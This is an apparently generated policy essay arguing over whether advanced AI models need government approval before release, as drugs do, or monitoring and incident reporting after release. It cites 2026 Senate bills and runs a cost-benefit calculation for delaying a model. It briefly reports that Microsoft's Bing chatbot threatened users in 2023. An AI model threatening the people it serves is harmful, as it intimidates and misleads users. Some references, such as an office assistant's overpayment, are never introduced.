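In medicine, monitoring supplements approval but does not replace it. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for safety. The following year, Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug. According to Gailmard and colleagues, it did not require them to report adverse reactions until 1962. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide also supports the case for approval.

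Several recent US proposals would give the government similar power over AI. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed by the Future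 of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would require independent testing and ban the most dangerous systems.

Supporters of monitoring argue that requiring approval before release could keep useful products off the market because of risks that may not be real. Gailmard and colleagues also point out that licensing and audits need skilled staff and money from the start, and governments often lack both. Incident reports could reveal gaps in the law, or show that some feared harms are less common than expected. California, New York and Illinois have so far based their AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

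Approval also needs a standard. In discussing a proposal to evaluate models before they help to build their successors, Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. This is harder to decide for a general-purpose agent than for a drug, because a drug only has to be safe enough for treating a particular illness. If a regulator wrongly rejected an agent, the mistake would also be hard to detect, because nobody would report the benefits they had missed.

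Casper and colleagues warn that demanding strong evidence of harm before acting can delay action for too long, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. The available evidence also tends to leave out what companies prefer not to disclose and what researchers find hard to measure. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as transparency requirements.

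This position partly overlaps with its opponents'. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse, but they also supported incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties should have been disclosed, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. The two sides mainly disagree about whether to hold back powerful models while evidence is gathered.

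The rule for acting on a drug signal shows why more data may not settle whether to delay a model. If a delay would cost $1 billion and releasing the model might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile when it would lower the probability of that catastrophe by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 100, and that the delay would remove most of it, should support the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000 should oppose it. A few years without a catastrophe would be compatible with either estimate.

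Approval offers less protection against slow, ordinary harms. A week-long evaluation would miss the office assistant's overpayment. A trial of several months might reveal it, but the kitchen firm would have to wait for the results, and by then the developer might have a new version to test.
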